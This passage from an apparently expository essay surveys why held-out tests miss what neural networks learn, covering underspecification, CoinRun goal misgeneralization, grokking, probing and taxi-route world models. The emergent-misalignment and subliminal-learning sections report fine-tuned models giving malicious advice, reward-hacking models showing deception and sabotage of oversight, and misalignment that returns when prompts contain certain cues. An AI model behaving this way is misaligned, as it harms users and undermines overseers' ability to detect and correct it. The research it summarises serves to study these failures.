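Differences in score between seeds can also arise by chance, from which items happen to be in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same. The smaller model's error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the researchers estimated that only 0.21 would remain with unlimited test data. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation came from real differences between the trained copies. Chance in the choice of test items is far too small an effect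 to produce a spread from 0 to 66 per cent.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for the same effect in many kinds of network. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many functions that do equally well on held-out data. Logically, a finite test leaves several functions possible. Underspecification is the practical form of this problem, and researchers can measure it by training again.

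Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. If *β* is the rate at which an infected person infects others, *D* the number of days a person stays infectious, *S* the number who can still catch the disease and *N* the population, the number infected, *I*, changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \frac{I}{D} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I$$

The approximation holds early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, so early data determine only the difference *β* − 1/*D*. Infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day both with *β* = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and with *β* = 1.2 and *D* = 1, so testing on held-out days from the same early weeks can't distinguish the two cases. But in the full model, 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 1.5 per cent in the second.

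For image recognition, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million other images. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
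| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Copies with nearly identical scores on ordinary images differed up to 20 times as much on damaged ones. The ordinary scores did not reliably predict which copies would do better on damaged images, which is unsurprising because those scores hardly varied. The larger network was much more accurate on every test, but its copies still differed.

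The medical results were less clear. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test, and a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. Ten copies of a network for skin conditions varied more than expected on one of the four skin types examined, a result with a 3 per cent probability of occurring by chance. With four comparisons, the chance of at least one such result could be as high as 12 per cent, so the skin result is weak evidence.

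Repeated training also helps to identify the cause of a failure. If a shortcut improves the score on the training source, training should favour it in every copy, and the copies should all fail in the same way. If the copies fail differently, the training data did not determine which function they learned. D'Amour and colleagues argue that in that case developers may be able to steer training towards a better function without lowering the held-out score.

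### A coin that is always on the right

Copies can also agree because the training data never separate two goals. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game for testing whether networks can handle new levels. The character starts at the far left, has to avoid obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin at the far right. In *reinforcement learning*, the program adjusts the weights to increase the reward. A held-out test uses new levels from the same generator, so the coin is at the far right in those too.

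Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The character still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The result was consistent across random seeds. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which a network keeps its skills in a new setting but applies them to a goal other than the one it was rewarded for.

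The raw score makes the failure look smaller than it is. In a replication with 100,000 training levels, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the character got the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.5 per cent, because it is often on the way to the end. The difference may reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than any learned tendency to collect coins.

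"Move right" and "go to the end wall" would also produce the same behaviour in ordinary levels. Langosco and colleagues told them apart using a wall that the character could pass through. The character reached the wall 114 times and continued to the right every time. A second output, called the critic, had learned during training to predict future reward. Its prediction was highest at the wall, before the character passed through, and a visible coin made no significant difference to it. The same training run had therefore taught the character to move right and the critic to associate reward with the wall, both in place of the coin.

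Saying a network has the wrong goal is a stronger claim than saying it fails. To justify the stronger claim, Langosco and colleagues compare how well the network's path is explained by the hypothesis that it is heading for some target and by the hypothesis that it is following a rule with no target. In a small grid, a path to the target's former location had a probability of about *e*<sup>−14</sup> under the first hypothesis and *e*<sup>−30</sup> under the second. For a memorized route that broke down when the starting point moved, the figures were *e*<sup>−72</sup> and *e*<sup>−69</sup>. The researchers acknowledge that this calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

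Varying the coin's position in only 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level was enough for a network to find it elsewhere. The problem was harder to fix in a maze with cheese in one corner, because the network kept relying on location until the cheese appeared over quite a large area.

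In another maze, the reward in training was a yellow line, and the test offered a yellow gem and a red line. The character chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Both choices fit the training data, just as ending a copied odd number in 0 fitted the data used to train Marcus's networks.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Moving the coin still tests the trained task, but in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training can also change behaviour well outside that task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The model then gave some malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect they named *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect by training on bad advice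 in eight subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls that Betley and colleagues included. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Training on insecure code in an educational context did not produce it either, so the flaws in the code were not enough on their own.

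The size of the effect depends on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original 20 per cent rate came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected after seeing the answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 coding examples and held out another 600. A held-out set of this kind shows whether a model has learned to write insecure code, but not how it responds on other subjects. To test those responses, they gave the models 240 unfinished sentences and had another model rate each completion from 0 to 10. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while a copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

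The coding score would also have been a poor guide to when this change occurred. In two runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 and 100 per cent of the insecure coding skill after eight of 40 steps, with no significant change in its other answers. By the end, its ratings were 3.1 and 4.4 points below those of copies trained on secure code. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore recommend stopping early. However, they judged a stopping point safe if they found no statistically significant difference, so they could have missed a small change.

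They also found that the seed still matters in models much larger than BERT. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds, and three more did so with only one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the drop was 1.0 point in one run, which was not significant, and 2.1 points in the other. Two runs per model, compared with McCoy and colleagues' 100, are too few to show how widely the results would vary.

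#### One rate, several kinds of misalignment

Equal scores on a misalignment test can hide differences too. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of behaviour separately, using 3,202 test items. They left out items from the same subject as the training data. If *r* is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and *r′* the rate afterwards, they report the change as a share of the possible increase:

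$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise in deceptive answers from 60 to 77 per cent, for example, gives a Δ of 0.425.

Models fine-tuned on a dataset of insecure code and models fine-tuned on a dataset of wrong mathematics both had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions. But the insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18, and the wrong mathematics raised deception by 0.31. When two fine-tuned models had identical rates on the eight questions, the largest difference between them in any single behaviour was typically 0.28, whereas resampling the test items would produce a difference of only about 0.07. The rate on the eight questions was still a good indicator of how much behaviour changed overall.

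The average change across behaviours was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, but only 0.079 and 0.001 for the two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B. Part of Ministral's change may reflect a loss of ability, since it also did worse on ordinary tests. Qwen may have changed so little because the fine-tuning method left important parts of its unusual design untouched. Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relationship with model size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only above 200 billion weights. The two studies used different training data and questions, and Domingues and colleagues' newer study could not test that threshold because its largest model had 70 billion weights.

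#### Where to look

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three subjects with four tasks, such as giving advice or summarizing, to make 12 kinds of prompt. They trained a model on bad answers to one kind and tested it on all 12. Misalignment carried over more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject, a pattern that can help researchers choose tests. An ordinary held-out set would have covered only the kind used in training.

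*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that test prompts generally drew more harmful answers the closer they were to the training data in the original model's activations. The average rank correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Researchers could therefore predict, to some extent, which unrelated-looking prompts are worth testing.

Tests may still miss misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common remedies, including mixing harmless examples into the training data and training on good answers afterwards. The treated models could pass the standard tests but became broadly misaligned again when the prompt contained certain cues.

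### Traits passed on through unrelated data

In emergent misalignment, someone reading the training data could at least see that it was bad. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also acquire a trait from data that looks harmless, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed their procedure:

1. They instruct a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
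2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers to questions about animals. The figure rose to 50.4 per cent in one student fine-tuned on number lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. A held-out set of number lists would measure how well the student continues such lists, but it could not reveal the preference, which appeared only when the student was asked about animals.

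How often the student mentioned wolves also depended on the text before the question. Fine-tuning had used Qwen's standard opening instruction, which gives the model's name and maker. When Nief and colleagues left it out of the test, the same student mentioned wolves only 12.9 per cent of the time.

They also argue that the effect comes from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a block of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, an addition of *rank* 8 has 16,000 adjustable values instead of a million. The preference was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

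Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all 160 million weights of Pythia, a small model. The effect therefore does not require LoRA, although LoRA may matter in larger models. The researchers compared each student with control students whose number lists came from a model without the preference. The table shows how many students named the animal with a higher probability than every control, and the typical increase among those students.

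| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Cloud and colleagues had an explanation for the first case. Suppose the student has the weights *θ* and the teacher *θ* + *δ*, where *δ* is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about *Jδ*, where *J* records how much each output changes with each weight. One small training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by *ηJ*<sup>T</sup>*Jδ*, where *η* is the step size. The overlap between this change and *δ* is

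$$\delta^{T}\left(\eta J^{T} J \delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, even if the input is unrelated to the trait. The same thing happened when Hinton and Plaut's network recovered old pairs by relearning others. The result doesn't guarantee that the student will show the trait, and it doesn't apply if the student starts from different weights.

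Pairs with different weights must pass on the preference by another route. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies but no other pattern. These still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the preference in Pythia, compared with 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. So part of the hidden signal is how often the teacher writes each number.

More serious traits, such as misalignment, can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Askin and colleagues trained student models on misaligned teachers' solutions to mathematics problems. The students gave misaligned answers to 25.6 per cent of questions about medicine and sport, compared with 6.7 per cent for the original model. In a variant, the students learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token in correct reference solutions that the teacher had not written. They still gave misaligned answers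 21.8 per cent of the time. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can also pass through the scores that one model gives to another's answers.

### How often these effects arise without being sought

Most of these researchers set out to produce a failure, so their results may be weak evidence about ordinary training. This objection is weakest for the seed studies, because McCoy and colleagues used a standard model, dataset and training program, and D'Amour and colleagues found some variation in every application they tried. Only the extra tests were unusual. The objection is also weaker for CoinRun, whose designers put the coin on the right in a game meant to measure generalization, years before anyone moved it.

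It applies more strongly to emergent misalignment, where the researchers supplied thousands of bad answers. Domingues and colleagues paired 12 of their 13 datasets with harmless counterparts that had the same prompts but good answers. Fine-tuning on the counterparts caused almost no change, which suggests that ordinary narrow training seldom causes broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues also tried data written by people instead of generated for the purpose. With this data, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

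Wang and colleagues studied models that had learned to exploit the scoring of real coding tasks, which is known as *reward hacking*. They found no broad misalignment, but they did find more deception and sabotage of oversight. Domingues and colleagues cite other work that reports emergent misalignment after reward hacking in a company's production training. A model that reward hacks could do well on held-out coding tasks scored in the same way, because the exploit would work there too.

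There is no comparable estimate for subliminal learning. Developers often train one model on another's outputs, so it has many opportunities to occur, but in these experiments the researchers had given the teacher its trait and knew what to ask the student. The transfer can also be beneficial. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, training on a well-behaved teacher's outputs brought misaligned students back close to the original model's level, even when the data was unrelated to safety. Finding out how often unwanted traits pass on in ordinary development would require testing students for traits that nobody had deliberately given their teachers.

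## Inspection of the network's internals

Behavioural tests reveal only the traits that someone thinks to test for. Researchers can also examine a network's weights and activations to try to work out the steps that lead from input to output, which is called *mechanistic interpretability*. The network for the rule of 78 had only 64 weights, so a single table could show stray connections that no test on legal patterns could detect. Larger networks take far more effort, and the most thoroughly studied example is a network trained on another arithmetic task.

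### Grokking

In *modular addition*, totals wrap around at a fixed number *p*, as hours do on a clock. With *p* = 12, 10 + 3 = 1. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of this and similar operations. They replaced each number with an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no information about the numbers' size or order, and they held out part of each table.

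In one experiment, on division with *p* = 97, the network trained on half the table and got nearly all of those examples right within 1,000 steps. Its held-out accuracy stayed close to chance for 100,000 steps and took almost a million to become nearly perfect. Power and colleagues called this late improvement *grokking*. It was typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalize. With more data, training and held-out accuracy rose together.

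An experimenter who stopped training the network after 10,000 steps would have correctly concluded that it had memorized its examples. The experimenter could not have told from the scores that more training on the same examples would change this.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums of two numbers modulo 113. Held-out accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent after about 10,000 passes through the training data. The researchers then worked out from the weights how the network was adding.

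### Addition by rotation

The network turns each number into an angle. For a whole number *k*, called the frequency, let *w* = 2π*k*/*p*. The network represents *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), does the same for *b*, and combines them with the standard formulas for the sum of two angles:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

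It then gives each candidate answer *c* the score

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

which is highest when *c* is the right answer.

On a clock with *k* = 1, each hour is 30°. To add 10 and 3, the network would start with cos 300° = 0.5, sin 300° = −0.87, cos 90° = 0 and sin 90° = 1. The formulas give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, which is 1 o'clock.

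The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours, 12 and 2, score 0.87. With *p* = 113, the right answer would lead its neighbours by only about 0.0015. Adding the scores for a second frequency increases the lead, as the table shows for the clock.

| Hours between candidate and right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with *k* = 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
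| Score with *k* = 5 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A sum of five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in its output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from those scores made the network worse, while removing all the others reduced its *loss*, the measure of error that training tries to lower, by 70 per cent. These results are stronger evidence than the fit alone, because they show that the network's answers depend on those frequencies.

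Once the researchers knew the method, they could look back at earlier stages of training. In the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized its examples without using the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built up the trigonometric method, but its training and held-out losses stayed flat, so testing did not reveal the change. The held-out score jumped only in a third phase, as *weight decay*, a setting that continually shrinks the weights, removed what the network had memorized. The researchers could measure the gradual progress only after learning the final frequencies, and they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

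The explanation may not cover every case. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or a similar setting, whereas Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step experiment. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace grokking to a difference in how training and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. They produced it with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains which frequencies two-layer networks use by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random initial weights give some features an advantage.

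### A second method with the same accuracy

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that another network can give the same answers by a different method. They used *p* = 59, which makes 3,481 possible sums, few enough to test them all. A standard transformer learned the method above, which they call the Clock. They then made the transformer's attention, which controls how much each token draws on the others, the same for every input. This version also got every sum right, but used a method they call the Pizza.

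The Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it works with the point halfway between *a* and *b*. The direction of this midpoint from the centre depends on *a* + *b*, and its distance from the centre depends on *a* − *b*. The score for a candidate *c* is approximately

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

On the 12-hour clock, 12 + 1 and 10 + 3 both make 1. The Clock gives the right answer the same score for both. With the Pizza, the first factor is 0.97 for 12 + 1 but 0.26 for 10 + 3. For 1 + 7, the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is at the centre and every candidate answer scores 0. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies. Its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, and was 91.4 per cent when they kept three.

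Some of this evidence is available without inspecting the network's internals. An experimenter who recorded the scores for all candidate answers, instead of just the chosen one, could see that the scores depend on *a* − *b*. But isolating the circles requires access to the weights, as does another of the researchers' measures, which compares how sensitive the output is to each of the two inputs.

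The answers don't identify the method here even though every input has been tested, whereas logical underdetermination usually arises because some inputs remain untested. The method doesn't matter to someone who only needs sums modulo 59, but it would be a mistake to study one network and assume that others with the same score work the same way. Only 34 per cent of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks placed the numbers on circles, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of networks with two to four layers. The researchers left the other methods largely unexplained.

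The number of methods also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies the different circuits. Two researchers could therefore agree about every weight in two networks and still disagree about whether the networks use the same method.

### Does a model of taxi routes contain a map?

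In modular addition, researchers already know the rule and ask how the network follows it, but for more complicated tasks they often ask whether the network has learned the structure behind its training data at all. Vafa, Chen and colleagues studied this question in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), using transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest". The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

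The usual test is whether the model's next turn is legal, meaning that the street exists. Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect Four, in which players drop disks into seven columns, to show how weak this test can be. If each column can hold 1,000 disks, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions.

They proposed stricter tests. The *compression* test checks that the model accepts the same continuations after two different routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The *distinction* test checks that it accepts different continuations at different places. They also forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, and counted how often it still produced a valid route.

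| Routes used in training | Legal next turns | Current intersection read from activations | Compression score (best is 1) | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 100% | 51% |

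Only one column comes from inspection. To get it, the researchers used a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some piece of information from a network's activations. The probe gave a favourable result for all three models, but the better behavioural tests revealed the problems.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. Even the random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They therefore ruled out the possibility that the model had a good map and only made occasional mistakes in writing out routes. They concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the street map.

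#### Looking inside the same model

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's activations and found an accurate map. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell whether the taxi was there with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They could also recover where a legal turn would lead in 89 per cent of cases, including at intersections they had not used to fit the probe.

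To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers edited its activations to change the taxi's recorded position to a different intersection next to the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the model then chose the correct turn for the new position. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it chose it in 8 per cent of cases when they inserted a random intersection instead.

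According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model produces bad routes because it stops tracking the taxi's position correctly. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activation. On long journeys far from the destination, which were very rare in training, the signal for the current position weakens and the pattern for a different intersection can become dominant. The model then outputs a turn that exists at that other intersection but not at the taxi's real position. Many of these mix-ups do no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns.

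The researchers also explain the poor compression score. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, the activations showed the correct shared intersection after both routes, yet 94 of the pairs failed the test. They failed because the remaining journey was difficult. When the researchers moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, even though the model still represented where both routes had ended.

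This overturns the earlier conclusion for the random-walk model, because a model with a good map can still produce bad routes. It doesn't overturn the conclusion for the other models. In one trained on shortest paths, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections to the same standard. Their account of the random-walk model may also be incomplete, because strengthening the correct position signal after every turn raised success with detours only from 63 to 72 per cent. Either the edit was imperfect or something else also goes wrong.

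### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked a similar question about physics. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the positions of planets in new ones almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the sun and planet and $r$ is the distance between them. If the model had learned to predict orbits using Newton's law, a little extra training should have been enough for it to predict the force correctly.

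The predicted forces were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fitted these forces, and it found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five groups of solar systems. The same program found Newton's law for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

The study's "inductive bias probe" is a behavioural test after further training, like the retraining experiments on unlearning, and doesn't examine activations. The comparison also favours the model that received the masses. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the orbits contain little information about one of the quantities in the force law. But this can't explain the whole result, because three of the five formulas leave out distance as well.

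Vafa and colleagues trained models to reconstruct the board in the game Othello from the moves so far. The reconstructed board was often wrong but still allowed exactly the right next moves. They took this as evidence that models group together positions with the same legal moves instead of learning the full state of the game. Beckmann and colleagues saw the same kind of grouping in the taxi model, alongside an accurate map, so the grouping alone is not evidence that a model lacks the finer distinctions.

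### Fractured and entangled representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks whose outputs were effectively identical on every input. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose their favourites from a set of 15 pictures, and a program then made small random changes to the networks that had drawn them to produce the next set. Each network received the position of a pixel and returned its colour, so the picture showed the network's output for every possible input.

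One of these networks drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues gave a second network the same layout but random weights, and trained it in the conventional way to draw the same picture. They then displayed the activation of every hidden unit in both networks as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the conventionally trained network, most units showed irregular patches, and symmetry appeared only in the final output.

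In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight moved the skull's mouth up or down and changing another made the skull wink, whereas changing single weights in the trained network distorted the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured*, because it handles one idea, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and *entangled*, because changing one feature disturbs others. They argue that this matters even when the output is perfect, because a network has to start from its existing weights when it learns something new.

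Kumar and colleagues also looked at the main combinations of units and changed many weights at once in random directions, because a combination of units could represent symmetry neatly even if no single unit did. The trained network still looked disordered, and the Picbreeder skull still changed in meaningful ways.

It is less clear what causes the difference. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the order of learning matters, because the skull's ancestors on Picbreeder were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls. They also suspect that searching without a fixed goal helps. Two studies from 2026 complicate this explanation:

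- *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) found that conventional training can produce well-organized networks, but only within a narrow range of depths and numbers of connections.
- *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with AI models that can interpret images. Changes to the weights of the resulting skull network were fairly smooth, but no weight neatly controlled the mouth or eyes.

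These results suggest that fracture is not an inevitable effect of conventional training, and that goal-free search alone may not prevent it.

The argument that large language models have the same fault is weaker, because much of the evidence is behavioural. For example, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. Kumar and colleagues infer that it used separate procedures for adding different things. But it might have had one procedure and sometimes misapplied it, much as the taxi model had one map and sometimes failed to track its position on it. Writing before Beckmann and colleagues found that accurate map, Kumar and colleagues mention the taxi results as a possible sign of fracture.

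### What probes and interventions can get wrong

A probe is itself a trained classifier, so it needs its own held-out test, and it can learn things that the network has not. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect this. To check a probe that identifies parts of speech from a language model's activations, researchers give each word in the vocabulary a random label and train a second probe of the same kind to predict those labels. The second probe can succeed only by memorizing which label goes with which word. If it does almost as well as the first, the first probe's high score may reflect its own ability to memorize.

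Another control is to probe an untrained network. Beckmann and colleagues predicted an intersection's latitude and longitude from the taxi model's activations, and their predictions accounted for almost 99 per cent of the variation. The same method still accounted for about half in a copy of the model with random weights.

Patterns in the activations need similar checks. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues re-examined a prize-winning result that categories form particular geometric shapes inside language models. They found that random collections of concepts form the same shapes.

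A probe can pass these checks and still find information that the network doesn't use. In the network for the rule of 78, a probe could multiply each input unit's activation by its number and add up the results, giving 12 for the pattern 147. The probe would get the sum right for every pattern, but the network never calculates it. The taxi models may provide a real example. Vafa and colleagues' probe read the current intersection from the shortest-path model 91 per cent of the time. When Beckmann and colleagues edited the recorded position in a model of this kind, the edit worked more often than not at only 15 per cent of intersections.

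But an edit can fail for other reasons. In the random-walk model, Beckmann and colleagues' edits succeeded 93 per cent of the time when they used the average activations for each intersection, but at most 59 per cent when they used the patterns their probe found. A researcher who tried only the second method would have underestimated how much the model relies on its map.

A successful edit can also be misleading. Suppose unit *u* is 1 when a picture contains a dog and 0 otherwise, but nothing later in the network depends on it. Unit *v* affects the output but is 0 for every ordinary picture, so the sum *u* + *v* indicates perfectly whether an ordinary picture contains a dog. If a researcher raises both units by 1, the output changes only because of *v*, which carries no information about dogs. The change would still seem to confirm that the network uses information about dogs. Comparing the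 edit with random edits of the same size might not expose the mistake. Changing each unit separately would, but a large network has far too many combinations of units to check them all.

### Inspection of large language models

Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand one layer performing one task. Large language models have many layers and perform a vast number of tasks, so researchers can explain only some of what these models do. These explanations are often less tidy than the Clock. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Anthropic's Claude added 36 and 59 partly by estimating the total.

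Much of the recent work uses *sparse autoencoders*, additional networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few recognizable features. This approach assumes that the model's computations can largely be broken down into such features, which the essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions. Even a long list of features may therefore omit part of what determines an answer.

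Work on language models in 2026 has mostly addressed narrower questions, such as how a model stores a fact. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) disrupted a model's knowledge of a fact in one kind of task, such as answering a multiple-choice question, and measured the effect on other tasks that used the same fact. For the official languages of countries, the average effect scores were only about 0.15 to 0.18, where 0 means no effect on the other tasks. The model therefore seems to store a fact in partly separate ways for different tasks, which is closer to fracture than to entanglement. A test in one format can thus be a poor guide to whether the model can use the fact in another.

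*The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) looked for signs in a model's activations of whether it knows about a subject, which could help detect knowledge that the model doesn't reveal. Across nine language models, several measures distinguished text about Harry Potter and Star Wars, which the models knew, from text about invented authors, which they didn't. The study used two familiar subjects to check that the result wasn't specific to one, but it compared both with the same set of invented authors, so the measures might reflect some other feature of that set, such as its style. Testing the measures on obscure but real subjects, only some of which a model had learned, would help rule this out.

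## Observation of systems in use

Inspection can reveal a flaw before it does harm, but developers often discover flaws only when a system receives inputs from a new source. The best-known story about this involves a network trained to detect tanks. In a common version, researchers working for the US Army had 100 photographs of tanks hidden among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a network on half of each group, and it classified the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tried it on new photographs, and it did no better than chance. The photographers had taken all the original tank pictures on cloudy days and the rest on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

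In this version the researchers did hold out half of their photographs. It didn't help, because clouds went with tanks in that half too.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of the story and concludes that it probably never happened. The versions disagree about the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the network relied on clouds, shadows, the time of day or the way someone developed the film. None leads back to an original report. The earliest full version the essay found in print is from 1992, by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called it a "legend", though Hubert Dreyfus told the story without calling it that in a book published the same year.

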